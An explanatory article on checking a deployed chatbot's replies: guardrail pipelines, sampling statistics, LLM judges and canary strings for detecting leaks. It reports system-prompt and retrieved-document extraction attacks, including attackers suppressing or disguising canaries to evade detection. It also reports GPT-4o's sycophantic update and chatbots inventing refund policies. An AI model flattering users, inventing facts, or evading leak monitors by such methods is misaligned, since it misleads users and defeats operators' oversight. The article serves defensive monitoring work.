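# Checking every reply of a deployed chatbot: automated detectors, language-model judges and how reliable they are

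## What can go wrong in a chatbot's reply, and how a check is scored

A chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots that companies and public bodies now run use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The organisation that runs the chatbot, its operator, does not write the answers and usually does not read them before users see them. To find out what the chatbot has been telling people, the operator can have people read a sample of the stored conversations, have programs check every answer, or do both.

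A *reply* here means one message from the chatbot to a user, and a check flags or passes each reply individually. A *transcript* is the stored record of a whole conversation, including the user's messages.

### From the user's message to the text on the screen

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about the British government's published guidance, is a good example because its makers have described in some detail how it works. The fullest account is the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), an official record of the tool at the time of a pilot with at most 2,000 users.

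When a person types a question into the government's app, the system first compares the text with regular expressions, which are patterns such as "characters, an @ sign, more characters". If it finds a phone number, email address or card number, it rejects the question and tells the user. Otherwise it stores the question and passes it on. A language model then judges whether the question is a jailbreak, an attempt to push the chatbot outside its intended use. A model also sorts questions by intent, since a greeting needs different treatment from a request for advice or a question about tax.

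The system then retrieves relevant guidance. An embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system looks for passages of guidance with similar numbers. The index covers about 100,000 web pages, cut into roughly 700,000 passages. The main model (Claude Sonnet 4, made by Anthropic, at the time of the record) receives the question, the best matches and the *system prompt*. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the user never sees. In GOV.UK Chat, the model is instructed to answer only from government guidance. It then writes a draft.

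*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page of the project's technical documentation, describes one more model call, which compares the draft with a numbered list of things to keep out. The list includes personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The model returns "False" if the draft is clean, or "True" and the numbers of the broken rules, such as "3, 4". Only a draft that passes reaches the user, with links to the pages it is based on. The question, the answer and the model's intermediate outputs then stay in a database for 12 months, where the team can examine them.

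A check can block a reply before it is sent but can only report it afterwards. Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying each piece while the model is still writing the rest, so a check that runs before sending has to scan each piece before it is displayed. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that operators can choose between on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud platform. In synchronous mode, the default, the filter holds each piece until it has scanned it, so the user waits a little longer. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends the pieces immediately while the filter scans them, and the filter can block only what has not yet been sent. A phone number is about a dozen characters long, so it could easily appear on the screen before the scan ends. Bedrock does not offer masking, which replaces sensitive details with a placeholder, in asynchronous mode.

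Checking replies after they are sent has some advantages over blocking them. A false alarm at that stage takes a reviewer a little time, whereas a false alarm before sending withholds a good answer from the user. A check on stored transcripts can also use what the user wrote next, and it can cover months of old replies when a new kind of error turns up. Operators may have legal reasons to search old replies. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, argues that a single wrong answer can, depending on the circumstances, require an organisation to find out whether other users were affected.

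### Three kinds of bad reply

A chatbot's reply can contain confidential text, personal data, and harmful or wrong content, and these tend to enter at different stages of producing the reply.

Confidential text is material that the operator or its customer meant to keep private. It may come from the system prompt, which is why GOV.UK Chat screens questions for attempts to expose it, or from documents the system retrieved. According to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*, an error in Microsoft's code let Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search an office worker's mail, summarise emails labelled "Confidential" in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. It did so even though organisations had set up data loss prevention rules, which restrict where sensitive material may go. The fault came to light on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft began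 to deploy a fix in early February.

How bad those replies were is debatable. Microsoft's statement to the BBC, which GMX carried, concerned emails "authored by a user" and kept in that user's own folders, so the assistant may often have shown people their own writing. DIGIT reported that the assistant could potentially reach whole threads, including incoming messages. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, refers to privacy breaches. Anyone counting the bad replies would first have to decide whether a reply is bad as soon as it summarises a labelled email or only if the wrong person reads the summary. The two definitions could give very different counts from the same transcripts.

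A chatbot's reply can disclose personal data, which is information that identifies or relates to a particular person. In June 2025 Barry Smethurst asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for a contact number for the rail company TransPennine Express. The Guardian reported that the assistant gave him the private mobile number of an unconnected WhatsApp user 170 miles away in Oxfordshire. Gizmodo (2026), drawing on an article by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review, mentions a software developer in Israel who began getting customer-service calls because Google's chatbot Gemini was giving out his number.

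In such cases, people usually suspect that the numbers were in the model's training data. Infobae's *El método con inteligencia artificial que utiliza una autoridad de Alemania* (2026) reports that Hamburg's data protection authority, which uses a chatbot to help draft letters about privacy complaints, assumes that the underlying OpenAI model very probably contains personal data. The authority relies on a 2024 opinion from the European Union's data protection authorities, which allows the use of such a model if the surrounding system stops the data from getting out. On that reading, checking the output is part of what makes the chatbot lawful to use.

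Harmful content is easier to list than wrong content. Hamburg's system, for example, has a filter for hateful, sexual and violent material and for self-harm. But a false statement about a refund looks just like a true one. In the best-known case, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that no such retroactive policy existed. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline liable.

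A Munich court ruled similarly in June 2026, though about a search product and not a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with search results, had linked two publishing companies to subscription traps and fraud. ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* reports that the summaries had confused the publishers with firms that really were shady. The court found Google directly liable, and Google said it would appeal. Google had argued that users know such answers can be wrong and can check the sources. The judges did not accept this. Kumari's *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?* reports their observation that the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if people had to verify each one.

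That reasoning could be a problem for operators that rely on a warning and a link. The official record of GOV.UK Chat, in its entry on human review, describes the user checking the linked pages. The German ruling is under appeal and does not bind a British public service, but an operator that expects courts to think this way has a reason to do some checking itself.

Some replies go wrong in more than one way. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man, by his full name, as the convicted murderer of two of his children. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* explains that the story was invented but included real details. The reply was false and about an identifiable person, so a personal-data detector and a fact check could each have correctly flagged it.

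### A million replies, a hundred of them bad

A hypothetical chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies a month, of which 100 are bad. The *prevalence*, the true share of replies that are bad by a stated definition, is 1 in 10,000. On an average day the chatbot sends roughly 33,000 replies, about three of them bad.

We now run an automated check on all of these replies. A *flag* marks a reply as bad, though it may be mistaken. Suppose, again only for the arithmetic, that the check flags 200 replies in the month and that 80 of these are bad. Every reply then falls into one of four cells.

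| | Bad replies | Good replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (hits) | 120 (false alarms) | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 (misses) | 999,780 (correct passes) | 999,800 |
| All replies | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

*Sensitivity*, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad replies that the check flags. The column of bad replies gives 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of good replies that the check lets pass, here 999,780 out of 999,900, or about 99.988%. The remaining 0.012% of good replies are false alarms. *Precision* is the share of flagged replies that are bad. The top row gives 80 out of 200, or 40%.

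These measures are easy to confuse. An operator who knows only that a check is 80% sensitive can't work out what share of its flags will waste a reviewer's time. Precision measures that, but it also depends on prevalence, and it drops as bad replies get rarer even if the check stays the same. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless at this prevalence, because a program that never flagged anything would judge about 99.99% of replies correctly and catch none of the bad ones.

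Many checks produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag a reply when its score is above a *threshold* chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold can only move replies from the "not flagged" row to the "flagged" row. Some of the 20 misses may become hits, and some of the 999,780 good replies may become false alarms. Sensitivity therefore rises or stays the same, while specificity falls or stays the same. Precision can rise or fall, depending on what share of the newly flagged replies are bad. An operator might reasonably set a higher threshold for blocking a reply than for sending a stored one to a reviewer, because a false alarm withholds a good reply from the user in the first case and takes up a reviewer's time in the second.

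Not every check has an adjustable threshold. The model behind GOV.UK Chat's output guardrails returns true or false, so the team would have to reword a rule or change the model to make it stricter. The model also reports which rule a draft broke, so the team can make a separate table for each kind of failure. Separate tables are useful because a check could catch nearly every phone number but hardly any invented refund policies, and a single pooled sensitivity figure would hide the difference.

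Another difficulty is that the operator sees only the totals on the right of the table (200 flagged replies and 999,800 others). People can learn the precision by reading all 200 flagged replies, but the 20 misses are somewhere among the 999,800 that nobody had a reason to read. To estimate sensitivity, the operator needs to test the check on a *calibration set*, a collection of replies that people have already labelled good or bad.

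### Reading some replies or checking all of them

Operators often combine people and programs. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), written as the service prepared to open the chatbot to everyone who uses the government's app, describes automated tests, experts who read conversation logs, and live monitoring that flags possible problems for human review. Hamburg's authority uses automatic filters and also requires its staff to review every draft that the chatbot helps to write. This is feasible for an office that received 4,220 complaints in 2025, but would hardly be feasible for a chatbot that sends a million replies a month.

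At that volume, people disagree about whether to rely on human reading or automated checks. Those who favour human reading point out that a person can open the source document, follow the whole conversation and notice a failure that nobody had written a rule for. Those who favour automated checks answer that a random sample of 1,000 replies from the running example would contain an average of 0.1 bad replies, while a program can check all one million. Such a program may search for canaries (unique strings planted in confidential material), detect personal data, or use a trained risk classifier to score text against fixed categories of harm. It may also be an LLM judge, a general language model that assesses another model's reply against written criteria. The two sides disagree about how many false alarms full coverage would produce, how much computing it would need, how much it would intrude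 on users' privacy, and how much a judge can detect from the reply alone. They also disagree about whether a judge gives the same verdict twice, whether its verdict matches a careful person's, and whether an operator can measure its errors well enough to correct for them.

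## Reading a sample of transcripts: its strengths and what a clean sample proves

A case from April 2025 supports the claim that people notice faults for which nobody has written a rule. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the automated tests had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

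This is slightly imperfect evidence for reading transcripts, because the testers were chatting with the model themselves and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But they sensed that something was wrong before anyone could say what, and a person reading stored conversations can do the same.

A reader can also see the whole conversation. Whether "Yes, that will be fine" is a harmless reply depends on the question it answers. OpenAI says signs of risk are sometimes subtle, spread over several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations, and someone who reads one message at a time would miss many of them.

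An Anthropic engineering guide on testing AI agents recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week, because this builds intuition about how a system fails and catches subtle problems that automated checks miss. Sometimes the check itself is wrong. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of test tasks. One of the company's researchers then found, among other problems, that the grading program rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the team fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%. Operators of live chatbots similarly use human readings to test their automated checks.

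### Why a small sample is enough for common faults

Suppose 5% of the replies in the running example give the wrong opening hours. A team that draws 1,000 replies at random will find about 50 with this fault. The 95% margin of error on its estimate is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the prevalence and n is the number of replies read. Here that is about 1.35 percentage points, so the team can say that the fault affects between 3.6% and 6.4% of replies, which is precise enough to decide whether to fix it.

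The total number of replies, N, hardly affects the margin of error. It enters only through a correction factor, √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which multiplies the margin. For a sample of 1,000 from a million replies, the factor is 0.9995, and for 1,000 from a billion it is even closer to 1. A chatbot with a thousand times the traffic therefore needs no more reading to measure a fault that occurs in 5% of replies equally well.

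YouTube uses sampling to measure how often people see videos that break its rules. *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google commissioned and paid for, reports that trained people review thousands of sampled views a day. YouTube estimated that 0.18% of views in the first quarter of 2021 went to rule-breaking videos, give or take 0.01 percentage points. That estimate took hundreds of thousands of sampled views in a quarter, even though the rate is 18 times the prevalence in the running example.

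### What follows from finding nothing

If 1 in 10,000 replies is bad, most samples small enough for people to read will contain no bad replies. Such a sample is somewhat reassuring, but a short calculation shows how common bad replies could still be.

If the true prevalence is p, a randomly drawn reply is good with probability 1 − p. The chance that all n replies in the sample are good is therefore (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

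(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the bound on p is roughly 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even complications in their series of keyhole operations.

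With 300 clean replies the bound is 1% (0.99% without the approximation), so a month of a million replies could still contain about 10,000 bad ones, a hundred times as many as in the running example. The 95% confidence level means that if the prevalence were 1% or more, a clean sample of 300 would appear at most 5% of the time. The probability that the prevalence is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand.

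A sample of 300 replies has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999^300) of including at least one of the 100 bad ones. The other 97% of the time, the team finds no bad replies, which is also the most likely result if the month had only ten of them or none.

| Replies read, none bad | Upper bound on prevalence | Bad replies this allows in a million | Chance that a sample of this size includes any of the 100 |
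|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 95% |

So a team needs to read about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply, and would find three on average. If it finds three, the 95% interval for the month's total is about 20 to 290 bad replies, so even this much reading gives only a rough count.

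The upper bound can also make the problem look larger than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the 95% bound to be conservative may backfire when the bound is used in later calculations. An operator that assumed a rate of 1% might hire enough staff to handle 10,000 bad replies a month when there are only 100. The paper recommends expressing whatever else the team knows as a prior distribution over the possible rates, and combining it with the clean sample.

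That seems right for planning. If the team already has good evidence that the rate is near 1 in 10,000, 300 more clean replies should barely change its estimate. But such evidence usually comes from an earlier period, and the operator may have changed the model or the system prompt since. The plain bound is crude, but it doesn't assume that the chatbot still behaves as it did then.

### How rare real cases are

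Some things that operators care about occur at a rate of about one in 10,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to the share of messages.

| What the estimate covers | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | Random messages to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
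|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Indicators of suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 10,000 |

These figures count people and messages that show certain signs, not bad replies, and ChatGPT may have answered many of them well. Bad replies to people with possible signs of psychosis or mania must be rarer than the conversations in which they could occur. The figures also depend on the unit. The share in the first row is seven times larger when OpenAI counts users than when it counts messages. In the second row, the definitions differ too. The figure for users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones and suicidal thoughts.

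OpenAI calls the numbers initial estimates that may change materially, and warns that small differences in method can greatly affect the results when events are this rare. For this reason, it also tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. In more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, a new version of GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines 92% of the time, against 27% for the previous version, according to OpenAI's automated grading. A test like this can show an improvement that would take a very long time to detect by reading random transcripts, but as OpenAI points out, the remaining 8% isn't a failure rate for ordinary users.

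### Convenience samples, clusters and tired readers

The table for clean samples is valid only if the team draws individual replies at random and recognises every bad reply it reads. In practice, reviews often don't meet these conditions.

Many teams read the transcripts that are easiest to get, such as conversations that users complained about. Anthropic's guide describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports only a weak correlation at Pinterest between the measured prevalence of rule-breaking content and the number of confirmed user reports. One reason is that some users don't report content they were looking for. Chatbot users may also not know that a reply is wrong, as when a customer who receives an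 invented refund policy has no reason to complain until the refund fails to arrive.

Complaints are a good place to find bad replies, but finding no invented policies in them puts no upper bound on how often the chatbot invents policies. Neither does a clean sample of a thousand transcripts if all of them come from Tuesday mornings, or if all are in English and the chatbot also answers in Polish. Increasing n doesn't help, because the formula doesn't account for replies that had no chance of being selected.

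Ten replies from one transcript can carry less information than ten from different transcripts, which is easy to overlook when counting replies. If a chatbot misunderstands a customer's contract, for example, it may get every answer in that conversation wrong, while the next conversation is fine. Survey statisticians adjust for this clustering by dividing the number of replies, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per transcript and ρ measures how alike replies from the same transcript are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

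Suppose a team reads 30 transcripts of ten replies each and finds no failures in the 300 replies. If ρ is 0.2, the effective sample is about 107 replies, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 2.8%. If ρ is 1, the team has in effect read 30 replies, and the bound is about 10%. The team can keep the 1% bound, however tightly failures cluster in the traffic, by drawing individual replies at random and reading the rest of each transcript only for context. It would then have to open about 300 conversations to check 300 replies.

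Readers can also miss bad replies. The Anthropic guide lists fatigue and differences between reviewers among the drawbacks of manual review. If a reader catches a fraction s of the bad replies they read, the chance of a clean report is (1 − sp)^n and the bound becomes 3/(sn). A reader who misses half of them can rule out only a prevalence above 2% with 300 readings, and needs 60,000 readings for a 95% chance of spotting at least one of the 100 bad replies. Nobody knows s, but a team could estimate it by mixing known bad replies into the sample. Readers may find this annoying, but it is probably worth it.

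A second reader also helps. Meta estimates the prevalence of rule-breaking content on Facebook and Instagram from samples that people label by hand. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. This catches careless mistakes, but careful experts can still disagree about what counts as bad. The psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

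### Reading more where trouble is likely

Reviewers who read a random sample put nearly all their effort into good replies. In stratified sampling, they divide the traffic into groups, or strata, read a larger share of some groups than of others, and weight the results by each group's true size.

Barnett illustrates the gain by comparing three ways of choosing 200 people for an opinion poll. A policy has 50% support in a group that makes up a tenth of the population and 5% support among everyone else, so overall support is 9.5%. A simple random sample gives a margin of error of 4.1 points. Taking exactly 20 people from the small group reduces this to 3.6 points. Taking 40 from the small group and 160 from the large one, and then giving the large group's result nine times the weight of the small group's, reduces it to 3.4 points.

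YouTube uses five strata, four based on a program's score for how likely a video is to break the rules and one for videos without a score. In a hypothetical population that Barnett built to resemble YouTube's, the lowest-risk stratum held 80% of views but received about half of the 4,000 daily readings. YouTube revises how it divides the readings each day, using the rates it found in each stratum over the previous 90 days. Barnett suggested that it consider using 30 days, since a 90-day average could hide a rapid change.

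Dobi and colleagues go further and give each item its own chance of selection, proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score. To correct for the unequal chances, they divide each item's contribution by its probability of selection. At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labelling and people check a random part of it, but the sampling would work the same way with human readers. In three policy areas, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one selected by views alone, for the same number of labels. The risk score can be poor without biasing the result. When Dobi and colleagues made it much worse in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the confidence interval became 63% wider.

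Favoring high-risk items too strongly when sampling can make the estimate less precise, because an item that had almost no chance of selection gets an enormous weight if it is selected anyway. Dobi and colleagues measure this effect with the Kish effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 readings have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4. In their simulation, raising the risk score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score unchanged.

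Targeted reading helps greatly in finding bad replies but very little in showing how few there are among the replies it doesn't target. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 bad replies in a million, and a crude risk score picks out 10,000 replies that include 80 of the bad ones. A team that reads 1,000 of those 10,000 will find about eight bad replies, while 1,000 random replies from the full million would include 0.1 on average. The team can then estimate that the targeted group contains roughly 80. The other 990,000 replies include 20 bad ones, and a sample of 1,000 from them will almost certainly contain no bad ones. By the rule of three, the team can then say only that those 990,000 replies include fewer than about 3,000 bad ones.

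The 20 are also the replies that the risk score failed to pick out, which is where a fault that nobody had listed in advance is most likely to be. Targeted reading is therefore weakest at finding unlisted faults, which human readers are supposed to be best at, so a team that does it should also read some replies chosen purely at random. Meta acknowledges that for the rarest kinds of violation it often finds too few examples for an estimate, even after sampling, and publishes only an upper limit. As Barnett notes, no sampling scheme can identify the particular bad items outside the sample, so an operator that has to write to every customer who received a wrong answer needs some other way to find them.

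### Forecasting failures that a test was too small to contain

A clean sample doesn't distinguish safe replies from near misses, and some of its good replies may have been near misses. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a good reply in a test might still produce a bad one once in 200 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this risk by sending the same query many times and counting how often the bad behaviour appears. They call this share the query's elicitation probability.

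Their forecast uses only the riskiest queries in a test set. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. For each of the ten highest scores, they calculate the share of test queries that lies above it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line and extend it, so that 1,000 test queries give an estimate for the riskiest query in 90,000.

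Jones and colleagues tried this with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. For most of the misuse experiments, they calculated the model's probability of writing one specific harmful output instead of sampling repeatedly, which takes a lot of compute. Their forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because a developer might release a model based on one. In the case Jones and colleagues highlight, forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

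The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average (on the logarithmic scale). The probabilities were tiny, so an error that large can still be small in absolute terms, but tiny probabilities add up over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

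The method also assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. This held in the experiments because Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool. They suggest that developers could build test sets from past usage or a small trial, and acknowledge that users may find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt. A chatbot operator who sampled many outputs for every query would also have far too many for people to read, so a program would have to recognise the bad ones, and someone would have to describe them beforehand. The method can therefore make a small test much more informative about a known fault, but people still need to read transcripts to notice unknown ones.

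A forecast that a bad reply will occur doesn't show what it will look like, and deliberately making a chatbot misbehave turns out to be a poor way to find out. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared methods for producing examples of a rare behaviour that resemble the ones a model produces by itself. To learn what the real examples looked like, they drew 50 million replies from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for each of 20 prompts. They labelled all one billion replies by simple text patterns, such as a swear word or a Chinese character, and built 21 tasks in which the behaviour appeared in between about 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 10 replies.

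None of the methods produced realistic examples with little computing. A special system prompt produced examples quickly, but they remained unlike the real ones however much computing the researchers spent on choosing the prompt. Training the model further on real examples eventually worked better, but it took about a million runs of the model to catch up with the methods that needed less computing. In one task the model had to explain the phrase "get sandbagged", and a swear word appeared in about 1 in 18,000 replies. The real examples that Xun and colleagues print are ordinary attempts at a definition that contain the word. The special prompt produced a burst of abuse with no definition, so a reviewer who had studied that output would have looked for the wrong thing.

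The replies in the benchmark were at most 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model was far smaller than those behind most public chatbots. Xun and colleagues also tried the methods that need little computation on four tasks with models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, and the examples were still far from the real ones. On two behaviours that only a language model could recognise, every method did worse than on the main tasks. The only approach guaranteed to give representative examples is to draw ordinary replies until a bad one appears. For a fault in 1 of 10,000 replies, this takes about 10,000 draws per example.

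## Searching every reply for planted marker strings

An operator can find leaks of confidential text that a sample misses by having a very simple program search every reply for a canary, a string planted in that text. If the canary appears, some of the text around it has probably leaked too. The name refers to the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character secret in the system prompts of 363 models and tried to extract it. They succeeded with 296 of them, and also with four models released later. They counted a model as leaking if it revealed the secret even once, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would see a leak.

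To make a canary, a program picks 32 random hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). There are 16^32, or 2^128, such strings, which is about 3.4 × 10^38. If the replies in the running example average 2,000 characters, a match could begin at about two billion places a month. Even if the chatbot wrote nothing but random hexadecimal digits, the chance of an accidental match in a month would be about 6 in 10^30. With a canary of only eight digits, such a chatbot would produce an accidental match about every two months. Real replies contain very little hexadecimal text, but some include order references or file identifiers that a short canary could match by chance, and using 32 digits takes no extra effort.

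The operator then puts the string in text that the chatbot should never reveal, such as the system prompt, a confidential document or the record of a fictitious customer. Each place needs its own string, and the operator records which string went where, so that a hit identifies the source of the leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents, instead uses the same marker in its public files and its unpublished test questions. If a model reproduces the marker, the maintainers have to find out whether the model's developers had access to the public files before they can conclude that the private questions leaked.

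### Finding the string in a reply

A model may change the marker slightly when it copies it, such as by writing "A3F9" for "a3f9" or adding a line break. The search program therefore normalises the reply first. *AgentFairBench* converts all letters to one case and each run of spaces to a single space. This doesn't help if the model puts a space in the middle of the marker, so a second search allows for small errors. It slides a window of the marker's length along the text and counts the edits needed to turn the window into the marker. A window counts as a match if it is at least 85% similar to the marker, which allows about four edits in a 28-character marker.

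With a long canary, chance matches are very unlikely even with this tolerance. About 1.8 billion strings differ from a given 32-digit canary in at most four digits, but a random 32-digit string has only about a 1 in 2^97 chance of being one of them.

A streamed reply arrives in pieces, and the canary may begin in one piece and end in the next. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The system collects the text in buffers and searches each buffer together with the previous one. If a 40-character buffer ends with the first ten characters of a 32-character canary, the next buffer starts with the other 22, so the joined pair contains the whole canary. The system releases the earlier buffer only if the pair is clean,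 so the user never sees a complete canary. A search of stored replies can join the pieces first.

### Why a hit is such good evidence

The canary check has almost perfect specificity. A false match is so unlikely that an operator could search a million replies a month for centuries without expecting one. The search is also fast. A month of replies in the running example is about two gigabytes of text, which an ordinary laptop can search in less than a minute. The search doesn't need a model, and the operator doesn't have to send the replies to another company.

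A hit also needs little interpretation. Reviewers can disagree about whether a paragraph is confidential or only resembles something confidential, but a planted string in a reply almost certainly came from where the operator planted it. However, a hit doesn't prove that the user wasn't allowed to see the text. If someone asks an assistant to display their own draft email and the draft contains a canary, the search will flag a good reply. Canaries therefore work best in material that no user should see, such as the system prompt or the fictitious customer's record.

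### Leaks that leave the marker behind

A search that finds no canaries is much weaker evidence than a match, because the chatbot can disclose the content without copying the string. If the system prompt says that staff may offer discounts of up to 15%, the chatbot can tell a customer this in its own words or in French. It can also copy one paragraph of a document whose canary is in another. The Copilot fault described earlier involved summaries of confidential emails, and a good summary would leave out a random string.

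A chatbot may omit the canary even when it reveals its instructions almost word for word. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source security tools. They built a chatbot on GPT-3.5 that answered questions about documents, and assembled 11 groups of 1,000 messages that had made it reveal its system prompt. By default, both tools put a canary before the system prompt, with 16 characters in Vigil and eight in Rebuff. Vigil's check caught none of the leaks. Rebuff's caught about 1% in four of the groups and almost none in the other seven.

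The search missed these leaks because the replies didn't contain the canaries. Gakh and Bahsi suppose that the model didn't treat the canary as part of its instructions and so left it out when repeating them. They also suspect that the punctuation around Vigil's canary made it look like a code comment that could be ignored. Moving the canary between two sentences of the system prompt didn't improve Vigil's detection and barely improved Rebuff's.

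Detection improved when the system prompt included a line explaining what the string was and when the model could include it. Rebuff's check then caught between 41% and 94% of the leaks, depending on the group, with an average of 72%. But the extra line makes a hit a little harder to interpret, because the model might now reveal only the string. Someone has to read the reply to see whether it disclosed anything else.

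These figures come from one chatbot with an old model and a system prompt a few lines long, so other operators shouldn't assume that their own checks would catch 72% of leaks. They can measure their own rate by making a test copy of the chatbot repeat its confidential text and checking how often the canary appears too. The less sensitive the check, the weaker the evidence that a month without hits was a month without leaks. If the check catches a share s of leaks and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of k leaks is (1 − s)^k. With a sensitivity of 72%, it would miss three leaks out of three only about 2% of the time. With a sensitivity of 1%, it would miss 100 out of 100 about 37% of the time. The misses may well not be independent, since a model that leaves out the canary once will probably leave it out again. A sensitivity measured on copied text also doesn't apply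 to paraphrases, for which it is close to zero.

Xie and colleagues got much better results by planting several canaries in the retrieved passages. A search of the replies caught 98.2% of ordinary attempts to extract the documents, probably because the attacks were designed to copy whole passages, including the canaries. In two further tests, where the attacker tried to keep the canaries out of the reply or to disguise the text, the search caught only 52% and 23% of attempts.

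To catch more of these, Xie and colleagues run the model a second time on the same question and documents, with an added instruction to output the canaries. If too few appear, the user's message is probably suppressing them. This raised detection to at least 94% in all three tests. The plain search takes little computing and raises almost no false alarms, mainly because it looks for so little. The full method needs about 1.9 times as much computing as an unprotected chatbot, and it raised false alarms on 0.08% to 0.15% of ordinary questions. In the running example, that would be roughly 800 to 1,500 false alarms a month, far more than the 100 bad replies.

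### Comparing replies with the protected text

A program can also search replies for the confidential text itself, which works even if the model leaves out the canary. However, comparing two long texts takes more computation than finding one short string, and the operator has to decide how much overlap counts as a leak.

One rule flags any reply that shares five consecutive words with the protected text. Another uses ROUGE-L recall, which takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the number of words in the protected text. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of leaks from retrieved documents, counts a passage as leaked if its recall is above 0.5.

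Suppose the system prompt includes this 13-word sentence: "Never offer a refund of more than fifty pounds without a manager's approval." The two rules give different results for three possible replies.

| Reply | Shares five consecutive words | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| "I must never offer a refund of more than fifty pounds." | Yes | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| "I can never offer you a refund of over fifty pounds without my manager's approval." | No | 10/13 = 0.77 |
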